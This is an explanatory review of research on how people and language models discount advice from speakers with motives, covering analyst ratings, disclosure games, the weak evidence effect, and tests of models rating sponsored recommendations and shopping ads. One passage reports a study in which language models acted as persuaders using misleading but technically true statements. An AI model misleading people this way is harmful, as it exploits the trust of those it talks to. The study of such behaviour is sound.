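Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated its shares "buy" or "strong buy". Analysts work for brokerages, which earn commissions when people trade. This gives them a motive to issue "buy" ratings, because almost anyone can act on a "buy", while a "sell" mostly concerns people who already own the shares. Some analysts have a further motive because their bank also underwrites the company's shares or bonds, meaning it manages their sale to investors. Researchers call these analysts affiliated.

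Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, studied how investors on the New York Stock Exchange respond to analysts' stock recommendations. An earlier version, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004), covers about 121,000 recommendations from 1993 to 2002, of which fewer than 5% were "sell" or "strong sell". Affiliated analysts were more positive than unaffiliated ones. Over a year, an investor who traded exactly as unaffiliated analysts advised would have trailed the market by 4.5%, compared with 17.8% for one who followed affiliated analysts.

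If analysts hardly ever say "sell", then "hold" is bad news and "buy" is fairly ordinary. Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared trades under $20,000, which mostly come from individuals, with trades over $50,000, which mostly come from institutions. They measured whether buyers or sellers started an unusual share of the trades on the day of a recommendation and the day after:

| Advice from an unaffiliated analyst | Large trades | Small trades |
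|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buying | Buying, about twice as strong |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Buying |
| Hold | Selling | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Selling | Selling |

Large traders treated each positive or neutral recommendation as if it were one level lower, while small traders took them literally. Large traders also reacted less favourably to a "buy" or "strong buy" from an affiliated analyst, but small traders did not.

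Malmendier and Shanthikumar accept that small investors probably responded as they did partly because they didn't know which analysts were affiliated. However, this doesn't explain why small investors took "hold" literally, since anyone who follows recommendations regularly can notice that nearly all are positive or neutral. Small investors also paid no special attention to analysts at firms that never underwrite anything, whose independence is easier to check.

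A separate study by Mikhail, Walther and Willis (2007) found a similar difference. Small traders were on average net buyers after analysts revised a recommendation, whatever the new recommendation was. They lost money on their trades, while large traders made money.

These studies measure trades rather than beliefs, and analysts may be too positive for reasons other than money. They often choose which companies to cover, and might pick the ones they sincerely like. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, try to separate sincere optimism from deliberate distortion. A small investor should discount a "buy" in either case, but one who fails to discount sincere optimism is misjudging the analyst's competence rather than their motives. Investors' failure to distinguish affiliated analysts from the rest is better evidence of poor vigilance about motives,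 although it is also the failure best explained by a lack of information.

### Listeners who are too generous to silence

In theory, when a speaker could easily prove good news and doesn't, listeners should assume the news is as bad as it could be, which forces nearly every speaker to disclose. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a game where a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information.

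An invented example shows how such leniency stops the theory from working. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, and the seller wants buyers to guess high. If sellers with a 3, 4 or 5 reveal it and the others stay silent, the right guess after silence is 1.5. If buyers guessed 1.5, a seller with a 2 would reveal it, leaving only sellers with a 1 silent. But if buyers typically guess 2.5, a seller with a 2 does better by staying silent.

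In the experiment, senders' decisions to withhold depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. So the senders understood that receivers were lenient and took advantage of it. Always assuming the worst would therefore be a mistake in such a market. With the invented numbers, a buyer who guessed 1 after every silence would be too pessimistic half the time, because sellers with a 2 also stay silent when other buyers guess generously.

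### Weak evidence from a speaker who could have shown more

A speaker who reveals one fact and withholds others gives the listener a similar problem. Suppose a prosecutor calls a single witness, whose evidence is only circumstantial. On its own, the testimony slightly favours guilt, but a juror might reasonably think that a prosecutor with anything better would have used it. When mild evidence for a claim makes people believe the claim less, psychologists call this the weak evidence effect.

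Samuel Barnett, Thomas Griffiths and Robert Hawkins study the effect in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* with a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, that a judge cannot see. Each contestant shows the judge one stick. One contestant gets a reward if the judge decides that the five sticks average more than 5 inches, and the other if the judge decides that they average less. The judge knows all this.

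Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" shows you a 6-inch stick. The table gives the chance that the average is above 5 inches, assuming each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from 1 to 9. It compares a contestant who picks a stick at random with one who always shows the longest.

| Stick shown | Picked at random | Always the longest |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 47% | 47% |
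| 6 inches | 54% | 3% |
| 7 inches | 61% | 20% |
| 8 inches | 68% | 46% |
| 9 inches | 74% | 69% |

If the contestant's longest stick is 6 inches, the other four are no longer than that, and nearly all of them would have to be 5 or 6 inches for "longer" to be correct. So you should now be almost sure of the opposite, even though the evidence you saw was true and pointed towards "longer". The contestant's choice is informative, unlike praise from the stranger with the $1,000 bonus, because the best evidence the contestant can show depends on the truth.

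Barnett and colleagues allow for speakers between these extremes. Let w* be the conclusion that the speaker wants the listener to reach. Every stick is a true piece of evidence, so the speaker chooses a stick u only for its effect on a literal listener:

P_S(u | w*) ∝ P_L0(w* | u)^β

As with β_S in the RSA models, a value of 0 means a random choice and higher values mean a stronger preference for the best option. The pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the stick in the usual way.

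Of the 804 people who took part, 723 completed the task and passed the attention checks. They first saw an example set of sticks measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and said which one each contestant would probably show. About two-thirds expected the strongest one. Participants then acted as the judge, saw one stick and gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. When the stick only slightly favoured the contestant who showed it, people who had expected the strongest evidence moved against that contestant, to an average of 34.7, while the others stayed at 50.1.

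So most people drew the right kind of inference, but much more weakly than in the last column of the table. The best-fitting β was 2.26. On the same assumptions about stick lengths, that describes a speaker who is only about twice as likely to show a 9-inch stick as a 6-inch one. People who had just predicted that the contestant would show the strongest stick then judged as if the contestant were much less likely to do so.

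The "minimum acceptable strength" model is a rival account that involves no reasoning about speakers. It assumes that people expect evidence to reach a certain standard and lower their belief if it falls short, whoever presents it. The simplest pragmatic model predicted the judgments no better than this rival did (scores of −6.7 and −6.6 respectively, where lower is better). Its score improved to −9.2 when Barnett and colleagues let it treat people differently according to the stick they had expected, but the rival model had no access to those expectations, and each score has a standard error of about 9. The stronger evidence for the pragmatic model is that the effect appeared in one group and not in the other, which a model that ignores the speaker gives no reason to expect.

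Even this is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign expectations at random. Those who expected weaker evidence might have been less attentive, although their written explanations suggest that many had thought about it. All participants had to consider the contestants' choices before judging, which may have prompted some to think about motives. Barnett and colleagues do not claim that people reason about motives spontaneously.

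### Misleading people with true statements

Outside a game, the listener usually has no list of what the speaker could have said instead. Fang and colleagues give the example of an investigator, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. They model credulous listeners, who assume the speaker wants to inform them, and vigilant listeners, who allow for bias. Credulous listeners learn quickly from cooperative speakers but are easy to mislead. Vigilant listeners learn more slowly but recover the truth more accurately, even from a speaker who only wants to persuade.

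Suppose a trial has four patients, and before hearing the results you think every number of improvements from zero to four is equally likely. The investigator can report that some, most, all or none of the patients improved, or that some or most did not. You hear "some patients improved".

- If you take this literally, it only rules out zero, and you expect 63% of the patients to have improved.
- If you think the investigator is trying to inform you, and favours precise statements, you expect 56%. "All improved" would have been more informative if it were true, but so would "most did not improve".
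- If you think the investigator wants to make the drug look as good as possible, you expect 38%, because they would have said "most" or "all" if they could.

The second listener reasons about the speaker but still wrongly takes the absence of "most did not improve" as mildly good news, even though a biased investigator would never have said it. Fang and colleagues' vigilant listeners avoid this kind of error by considering what else the speaker could have said. Real listeners seem not to, judging by the 2026 study by Fang and colleagues that *Under the Influence* cites.

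Selective truth also appears to work well in practice. In a randomised experiment, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) found that outright falsehoods were no more persuasive than selective facts (*Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*). *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) analyses conversations in which a person or a language model tried to persuade someone. Persuaders who made misleading but technically true statements were more likely to succeed (an odds ratio of 1.58, after allowing for other tactics). Human judges and language models disagreed more about which statements were misleading than about any other tactic. But only 51 of the 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without false ones, so the study provides little evidence about speakers who stick to the truth.

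People can also notice when a speaker argues more than the occasion requires. *The lady doth protest too much!* reports an experiment by Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues in which 60 people read text-message conversations. In each, one character mentioned something they had done and gave either no explanation or four good reasons. When the action was trivial, such as ordering takeaway, participants inferred from the reasons that the speaker had expected disapproval. They did not predict that the listener would think better of the action when reasons were given, but they did predict this for serious decisions such as moving to a new apartment.

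Pulapura and colleagues suggest that for trivial actions, the suspicion cancelled out the value of the reasons. They found no case in which giving reasons lowered the final opinion, so their evidence does not show a true backfire. The serious conversations also differed in that the listener had indirectly asked for an explanation. People may find unrequested reasons odd, whatever is at stake. The researchers also asked participants what the speaker had expected, which prompted them to think about why the speaker was arguing.

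### Why people did better in the vignettes

The vignettes told people about every bonus and let them compare bonuses of different sizes. Small investors had to notice that analysts rarely say "sell", and someone reading about a drug trial has to think of what the investigator left out. The vigilance model starts from a known message and a set of possible motives, so it shows what a listener should conclude after noticing these things.

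But hidden motives cannot explain the coin-jar results, because estimators read about the conflict in bold type. Part of the explanation is that each estimator saw only one payment scheme and had no other incentive to compare it with. The measures also differ, since the closest fits in the vignettes were to ratings averaged across people. The estimators also look better on average. Advice was about $2 too low under one payment scheme and about $2 and $6 too high under the other two, and estimators subtracted an average of about $2, $3 and $6, respectively. The correlation between the two sets of numbers is about .98, although three points are very weak evidence. Individual estimators who knew about the conflict still lost money, and their estimates were wrong by an average of $6.69 a jar.

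## Controlled tests of language models against the rational model

Wu and colleagues gave language models two tasks that psychologists had already given to people. They presented the results at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 and revised the paper in February 2026. Experiment 1 uses the game in which player 2 sees either player 1's advice or player 1's actual answer. Experiment 2 uses the vignettes about credit cards, houses and prescriptions, and compares the language models' ratings with those of the rational vigilance model.

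### Advice and spied answers

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which can both read images, played the circle game that Watson and Morgan had designed for people. In the original game, a two-second limit made people unsure of their answers. Such a limit makes no difference to a language model, so Wu and colleagues instead made the pictures harder to read by adding translucent squares, rectangles and triangles and increasing the colour saturation. They added more shapes and more saturation to player 2's pictures, and also rotated them. In one pair, player 1 saw 3 blue and 6 yellow circles and player 2 saw 5 blue and 8 yellow, so the right answer (blue minus yellow) was −3 for both.

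The same model played both sides, 30 times for each pay scheme and prompt style, with 20 pairs of pictures per game. The cooperative and competitive pay schemes worked as they had for people, with $1 at stake on each question. Wu and colleagues asked for player 2's revised guess either as a number alone or after chain of thought.

Both models moved further towards a spied answer than towards advice, as people had. They also moved further when the players were cooperating, and the pay scheme affected them more than it had affected people. Wu and colleagues found the same patterns when they repeated the game with squares, triangles and stars in 30 colour pairings, with 10 pictures per game.

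The prompts made the difference between advice and spying obvious. They told both players that advice did "not have to be honest" and told player 2 that spying always revealed player 1's real guess. They also called the other player an "opponent" even when the two were cooperating, which may have made the models warier than the pay scheme justified.

Advice could also have had less influence even if player 2 wasn't being vigilant. A player 1 who wants to mislead sends a number that differs from their real guess, and player 2 might reject it because it looks wrong for the picture, without considering why player 1 sent it. Showing player 2 the same numbers under both labels would rule this out.

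### Why chain of thought increased the shift

When the models reasoned before answering, they moved more than 60% of the way towards player 1's number in three of four cases (two models, each tested with advice and with spied answers). People moved just over a third of the way. Wu and colleagues conclude that chain of thought can "inadvertently amplify trust in social information" and make a model less vigilant, but they did not test why.

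Some of the models' extra movement may have been good judgment, because their own answers were less accurate than people's. Before seeing anything from player 1, people got 55% of the pictures right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 41% to 43%, and GPT-4o got 16% to 18%. Suppose player 1's spied answers are right half the time, and the two players' mistakes are unrelated. When their answers differ, player 1's is then more than four times as likely to be right as GPT-4o's (0.82 × 0.5 against 0.18 × 0.5). Under the same assumptions, a person with 55% accuracy should slightly favour their own answer, but a model that moved as little as people did would have made too little use of player 1's more accurate answers.

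The models generally moved about as far after a correct first guess as after a wrong one, so Wu and colleagues argue that the difference in accuracy is not a concern. This result suggests that the models could not distinguish their good guesses from their bad ones, but it doesn't show that a player who is usually wrong should move as little as one who is usually right.

Accuracy is a weaker justification for trusting a competitor's advice. In the repeat with other shapes, chain of thought tended to move the models further towards both advice and spied answers, under both pay schemes. The prompt had told player 2 that player 1 saw a simpler version of each picture. A model that writes out its reasoning may give this fact a lot of weight and give too little to the fact that a competitor gains by lying. Vigilance about competence would then be reducing vigilance about motives, but no one has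 checked the written reasoning for this.

Reasoning has had the opposite effect in some later studies. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that chain of thought reduced how often twelve models went along with a unanimous majority, from 13.3% to 6.7% on the same questions. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), reasoning was the only intervention that made models both better at resisting wrong answers from other models and readier to accept right ones. But that result holds for subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer. Reasoning helps less with a noisy picture, where the other player's number may be the best evidence available.

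*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports that switching on reasoning reduced the effect of user preferences and emotional appeals on models' choices, or left it about the same, but more than tripled the effect of worked examples in the prompt. In their written reasoning, the models seemed to discount the social pressure and treat the examples as evidence about the task. If that is right, reasoning should make a model move further towards a spied answer, which is evidence, and less far towards a rival's advice. Wu and colleagues' models moved further towards both with reasoning.

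### How to run the vignette test

Experiment 2 asks each language model to rate the same recommendation from 16 speakers, who differ in how close they are to the listener and in how much they stand to gain:

| Scenario | Speakers | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Romantic partner, close friend, neighbour, stranger | Referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 |
| House | Estate agent who is the listener's mother, a friend, recommended by someone, or found online | Commission of 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% |
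| Medicine | Doctor who is the listener's mother, a friend, recommended by someone, or found online | Drug-company payments of $0, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 |

In the prompt for the medical scenario, you feel quite ill and go to a clinic. The doctor tells you that you have a serious fungal infection and must immediately start taking a new drug called Zorcidac. You then learn that the manufacturer has been paying some of the doctors who prescribe Zorcidac, and that other treatments exist.

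The prompt next identifies the speaker, for example as a doctor you found online who has received $10,000 for prescribing the drug. The language model then rates Zorcidac from 0 (much more likely to be a worse cure than the alternatives) to 100 (much more likely to be a better one). This rating is the influence score. The other 15 speakers follow in random order in the same conversation, each as a hypothetical variation on the first.

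In a separate conversation, the language model gives each payment an incentive score for how beneficial it would be for the doctor, from 0 ("would not matter at all") to 100 ("extremely good"). In a third conversation, it gives each of the four doctors a trust score for how they weigh their own interests against yours, from 0 ("entirely self interested") to 100 ("only cares about you"). Dividing the trust scores by 100 puts them on the scale of λ, the speaker's benevolence. Because the conversations are separate, the language model cannot adjust its trust scores to fit the influence scores it has already given, as people in the original study could have done.

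Wu and colleagues then fitted the rational vigilance model to each language model's own trust and incentive scores. The fitted model predicts how good Zorcidac would seem to a rational listener who shared the language model's opinion of each doctor and each payment. Finally, they correlated these predictions with the influence scores.

The table below shows the procedure for four of the 16 speakers. It uses invented scores and the simplified two-option model from earlier, with β_S = 4.

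| Speaker | Trust score | Incentive score | Rational prediction | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor friend, no payment | 80 | 0 | 96% | 85 |
| Doctor friend, $10,000 | 80 | 90 | 93% | 70 |
| Online doctor, no payment | 30 | 0 | 77% | 65 |
| Online doctor, $10,000 | 30 | 90 | 55% | 40 |

The last two columns have a correlation of 0.96, even though every influence score is well below the prediction. A language model can also score well with odd opinions about doctors. If it trusted strangers more than friends, the prediction would reflect that, and the language model would only have to be consistent.

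Wu and colleagues ran each scenario in two roles. In the first-person role, the language model is the listener ("you find yourself feeling quite ill"). In the assistant role, a user describes the same situation and asks for the ratings ("I found myself feeling quite ill"). The wording is otherwise almost identical. In each role, most language models answered directly, with a limit of 10 tokens, and also with chain of thought, with a limit of 750 tokens. Wu and colleagues tested reasoning models only with the 750-token limit, because these models reason by default. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, was 1 throughout.

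Wu and colleagues ran most language models 40 times on each scenario under each type of prompt. They ran GPT-4o 80 times because they had spare computing credits, and the reasoning models 10 times because those were expensive. They do not list the values they used for the rational model's parameters and refer to earlier papers by Oktar and colleagues for details, so anyone repeating the study would have to decide how to fit the parameters.

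### Results for ten systems

Wu and colleagues report three correlations for each system, averaged across scenarios and prompts:

| System | Language model with rational prediction | Rational prediction with people | Language model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (large) | 0.911 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3-70B (large) | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (large) | 0.845 | 0.889 | 0.941 |
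| Gemini 2.0 Flash (large) | 0.788 | 0.901 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.716 | 0.869 | 0.712 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.705 | 0.894 | 0.861 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (small) | 0.608 | 0.813 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.2-3B (small) | 0.349 | 0.586 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.326 | 0.492 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3-4B (small) | 0.288 | 0.340 | 0.266 |

The first column measures whether a language model's judgment of the product is consistent with its own judgment of the speaker's motives. The second compares the rational model's prediction, which still uses the language model's trust and incentive scores, with people's ratings. The third leaves out the rational model and compares the language model's influence scores with people's ratings.

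Comparing the first two columns helps show where a model fails. Llama 3.1-8B's trust and incentive scores led to predictions that matched people fairly well (0.813), but its own influence scores matched those predictions less well (0.608). Apparently, its trust and incentive scores were sensible but its influence scores did not fully reflect them. Gemma 3-4B did badly on both measures, so its trust and incentive scores were probably already poor.

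Among the three Llama models, the one with 70 billion parameters had the highest correlation with the rational prediction, followed by the models with 8 billion and 3 billion. The models come from different releases, so size may not be the only reason for the differences.

Wu and colleagues found that people's ratings usually correlated more strongly with the influence scores of the four large non-reasoning models than with the rational prediction. This held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model, role and prompting method, although the margin was only 0.002 or 0.003 in three of Llama 3.3-70B's four combinations. The researchers suggest that these models may have picked up some of the heuristics and biases people use when judging advice. They say the pattern never occurred in the small models, but their detailed results show it in 3 of 12 combinations. In one of these, people's ratings had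 a correlation of 0.513 with Gemma 3-4B's scores and 0.240 with the rational prediction.

Chain of thought made no significant difference in this experiment. GPT-4o's correlation with the rational prediction was between 0.899 and 0.925 in every role and with either type of answer. This is consistent with the result of Experiment 1, because correlation doesn't measure the overall level of trust.

Wu and colleagues also report that models handled differences between incentives better than differences between speakers, but that comparison is hard to interpret. The figures for incentives are averages of correlations calculated separately for each speaker. Each correlation covers only four incentives, so it will usually be high if the ratings move in the right direction. The figures for speakers are identical to the overall correlations with people's ratings, so they depend on the incentives too.

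### What went wrong with the reasoning models

The low averages for the reasoning models partly reflect the role in which they answered:

| System and role | Language model with rational prediction | Rational prediction with people | Language model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, as listener | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.909 |
| o1, advising a user | 0.646 | 0.882 | 0.813 |
| o3-mini, as listener | 0.764 | 0.868 | 0.772 |
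| o3-mini, advising a user | 0.667 | 0.870 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1, as listener | 0.793 | 0.823 | 0.841 |
| DeepSeek-R1, advising a user | −0.141 | 0.160 | 0.445 |

As listeners, all three were close to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which averaged 0.788. All three did worse when advising a user, and DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational prediction fell below zero, even though the change was little more than replacing "you" with "I". The same change never moved the correlation by more than about 0.03 for any of the four large non-reasoning models.

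Wu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1's result as "complete insensitivity" to trustworthiness and incentives, but the other two columns suggest a more complicated problem. DeepSeek-R1's influence scores were not random, since they still had a correlation of 0.445 with people's ratings. The correlation between the rational prediction and people's ratings fell from 0.823 to 0.160. People's ratings were the same in both rows, so the prediction must have changed. Either DeepSeek-R1 gave strange trust or incentive scores when advising a user, or the fitting went wrong. Its vigilance may also have been poor, but a correlation with a faulty prediction can't establish that.

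The 750-token limit may explain some of this. A reasoning model uses tokens to think before it answers, and OpenAI counts these hidden tokens towards the limit a developer sets. Willison reported in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that OpenAI suggested a budget of around 25,000 tokens for the first versions of o1. Wu and colleagues allowed 3% of that. A model that reaches the limit while still thinking may return no answer, and Wu and colleagues do not report how often this happened or how they handled it.

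The limit probably isn't the whole explanation. Rating a doctor from 0 to 100 takes much less thought than solving a hard mathematics problem, and o1 could hardly have reached a correlation of 0.909 with people if most of its answers had been missing. DeepSeek-R1 may also have run on a service that counts reasoning tokens differently.

Using only 10 runs probably mattered less. Suppose a model's true ratings of the 16 speakers have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each rating varies by a further 15 points from run to run. If the researchers averaged the ratings before comparing them with the prediction, a true correlation of 0.90 would appear as about 0.89 with 40 runs and 0.86 with 10. Noise in the trust and incentive scores would lower the correlation a little more, but not to −0.141.

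Alternatively, a reasoning model may take the question more literally. The question is about the offer's quality, and a credit card's terms are the same whoever recommends it. Citi sells a real card called Double Cash, so a model that had learned its terms could reasonably rate it about the same whether a partner or a stranger recommended it. The correlation would then depend mostly on small, accidental differences between ratings. Publishing the ratings for each scenario would help settle this, because Zorcidac appears to be invented and no model could have learned whether it works.

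For these reasons, Experiment 2 is weak evidence that reasoning makes language models less vigilant. The three reasoning models also differed from the other systems in their training. A better test would compare the same model with its reasoning switched on and off, under a generous token limit.

### Evidence from newer models

All ten systems date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment on models from 2026, though several studies from that year test related abilities.

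*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) comes fairly close to testing learning from motivated testimony, because its speakers are prosecutors and defenders who want a particular verdict. Large models' judgments correlated moderately with Bayesian predictions. The models tended to discount weak evidence that arrived late and contradicted stronger evidence they had already seen, and they still deviated from Bayes' rule when the prompt told them to follow it.

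The gap between having an opinion of a speaker and using it, which showed up in Llama 3.1-8B, also exists in some recent models. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed and one had a better record of being right. They asked in one conversation which source had been more reliable, and in another which claim the model supported. They then swapped the two records and measured how many percentage points the choices moved towards the source that now had the better one:

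| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All else being equal, a Bayesian listener should side with the source that has the better record. GPT-6 Sol always did, while Qwen3.8-27B recognised the better source almost every time but ignored this when choosing. Newer models vary in how well they do this, so a result for GPT-4o is weak evidence about any particular successor. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence increased how much two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models responded to the sources' records, by 39 and 47 percentage points. However, the scenarios concern competence, and a model that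 ignores a source's record might still react to a bonus.

Models do not always change their answers when they write down doubts, either. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) had six models estimate a figure from a workplace conversation in which one analyst cited an impossibly precise statistic. When shown the statistic alone, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the flaw every time. In the conversation, its written reasoning questioned the statistic only 15% of the time, and in about two-thirds of those cases it still endorsed the analyst. A prompt to check the numbers made several models more distrustful but not more vigilant, in the terms used here, because they trusted valid statistics less as well as impossible ones.

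Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested small reasoning models against a Bayesian benchmark that specifies an amount, which a correlation does not. The models answered multiple-choice questions with four options, with and without a hint that someone thought the answer was, say, C. If the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, the likelihood ratio for C is:

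P(hint C | C is right) / P(hint C | C is wrong) = r / [(1 − r)/3] = 3r / (1 − r)

When a source says the answer is C, the odds of C should be multiplied by 7 if the source is right 70% of the time, stay the same if it is right 25% of the time (the chance rate), and fall to zero if it is never right. But Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B became substantially more likely to choose C even when the prompt said the source was right 25% of the time, or never. They became less likely to choose C when the hint said explicitly that C was not the answer.

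Guo and colleagues also attributed hints to an openly malicious source. Such a hint should, if anything, count against the suggested answer, but the models still shifted slightly towards it. In the same study, a hint from a professor moved the models more than one from a friend or a dog, but hints from the friend and the dog had almost the same effect.

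## Tests closer to use: sponsored videos and agents that take advice

The vignettes stated every speaker's incentive outright. An assistant that summarises a sponsored video or searches an online shop has to detect the speaker's motive itself, among much other information. Wu and colleagues' third experiment used real advertisements. In 2026 several other groups tested agents, language models that carry out tasks such as browsing, buying and choosing code.

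### Sponsor messages from YouTube

Wu and colleagues picked 300 videos at random from SponsorBlock, a database of the sponsored segments in YouTube videos. For each one, they collected the transcript of the sponsor message, the video's title, and the channel's name and description. A language model's training might already bias it for or against brands such as NordVPN or Squarespace, so they had GPT-4o rewrite the transcripts without brand names while keeping the tone. But some of the examples in GPT-4o's instructions added praise, replacing NordVPN with "a leading virtual private network service" and Squarespace with "a popular website-building platform".

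GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B then rated how the product compared with its alternatives, how good the sponsor deal was for the YouTuber, and how much the YouTuber cared about the viewer. As in the vignette test, each kind of rating came from a separate conversation, and Wu and colleagues compared the product ratings with the rational model's predictions from the other two. The table gives average correlations across the versions of the prompt:

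| Model | Vignettes | Videos | Videos, with a sentence about motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The 12 correlations behind the middle column range from −0.01 to 0.19. With 300 videos, a correlation must exceed about 0.11 to be distinguishable from zero, and only three of the 12 do.

For the last column, Wu and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt that asked the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". All 12 correlations rose, and the highest reached 0.31. They mark eight of the increases as statistically significant. Only three of those eight are significant under the ordinary two-sided form of the test they name, Fisher's r-to-z test, applied to the printed correlations with 300 videos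 per condition. More might be significant under a version that accounts for both conditions using the same videos.

It is also unclear what the sentence changed. Wu and colleagues added it to the questions about the YouTuber and the sponsor deal as well as the question about the product, so the rational predictions changed too. Some of the improvement may come from different answers about the YouTubers, rather than better use of the models' original answers. The sentence also names the two factors that the researchers use to score the answer.

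Wu and colleagues tried two other prompts on GPT-4o. One, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation, asked what the speaker was trying to achieve. The other asked whether the recommendation might be biased, and what motivations or incentives could be behind it. The average correlations were 0.06 and 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the original sentence. But the Gricean prompt did better than the original sentence when GPT-4o used chain of thought to advise a user (0.18 against 0.14).

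### Short and long messages

If irrelevant details were distracting the models, they should do worse on longer messages. Wu and colleagues compared the shortest quarter of the transcripts with the longest, keeping the sentence about motives in the prompt. When GPT-4o answered directly as a listener, its correlation was 0.386 for the short transcripts and −0.001 for the long ones. Llama 3.3-70B did better on the short transcripts with every version of the prompt, by 0.06 to 0.16.

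Other figures in this comparison suggest an error. Six of the 24 correlations are zero to fourteen or more decimal places, such as −1.67 × 10⁻¹⁶. Real ratings of 75 different videos would practically never give a correlation so close to zero. A computer produces such numbers when one of the two lists is constant and only rounding errors remain. The correlation is then undefined, so it is not evidence that the model ignored motives.

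The language model may have given every product in that quarter the same rating, or the rational model may have made the same prediction for every video. The second would happen if the researchers refitted the rational model to each quarter and got a β_S of 0, the value for a speaker who talks at random. In all eight comparisons without such a figure, the short transcripts had the higher correlation. The pattern may well be real, but long messages could also differ from short ones in what they advertise.

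### Other reasons for a low correlation

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' vigilance weakens in realistic settings, but the correlations could have fallen this far even if the models had reacted to motives exactly as before.

The correlation between a model's ratings and the rational predictions depends on how much the speakers' motives vary. In the vignettes, speakers ranged from a stranger with a large payment to a romantic partner with none. Every YouTuber in the sample was a stranger with a sponsor, and the model was not told how much the sponsor had paid. Suppose a model's rating is the rational prediction plus the effect of unrelated factors. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 15 points and the effect of the other factors has a standard deviation of 7, the correlation is 15/√(15² + 7²) = 0.91. If the predictions for the videos have a standard deviation of only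 3 points, and differences between the products add variation with a standard deviation of 15, the correlation drops to 3/√(3² + 15²) = 0.20, even though a one-point change in the prediction still changes the rating by one point.

The products probably mattered too. The vignettes asked about the same credit card 16 times, so only the speaker gave a listener reason to change the rating. The videos advertised products ranging from mobile games to online therapy, and a sensible listener would rate some of these higher than others whoever recommended them. The rational model, however, only includes information about the speaker. Wu and colleagues raise the similar possibility that the language models were responding to signs of the speaker's competence.

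The procedure also changed. The model saw each video in a new conversation, so it could not compare speakers as it had in the vignettes, and it rated each video only once. The question about how much the YouTuber cared left out the sponsor message, so the model had to judge this from the title and channel description.

Wu and colleagues did not collect human ratings of the videos. People might not have matched the rational model any better, since they would also have had opinions about the products. A clearer test would keep the sponsor message the same and change only what the prompt said about the YouTuber's payment. Researchers studying shopping agents have done something similar by randomly attaching advertising labels to products.

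### Shopping agents and advertisements

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices and ratings, and randomly gave some products a tag saying "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because they assigned the tags at random, any effect on the agent's choices came from the tag and not from the product:

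| Chance of buying a product that starts at 10% | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a "Sponsored" tag | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| With an "Overall Pick" tag | 24% | 20% | 43% |

So all three agents discounted advertising slightly. This looks like vigilance, but the penalty makes sense only if sellers mostly advertise their weaker products.

The seller usually buys a better position, and the agents did not discount that nearly enough. Suppose a product at the bottom of the page has a 10% chance of selling, and the seller pays to move it straight up to the top row. Taken together, the published estimates imply that even with the "Sponsored" tag, its chance would rise to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position, but this made little difference.

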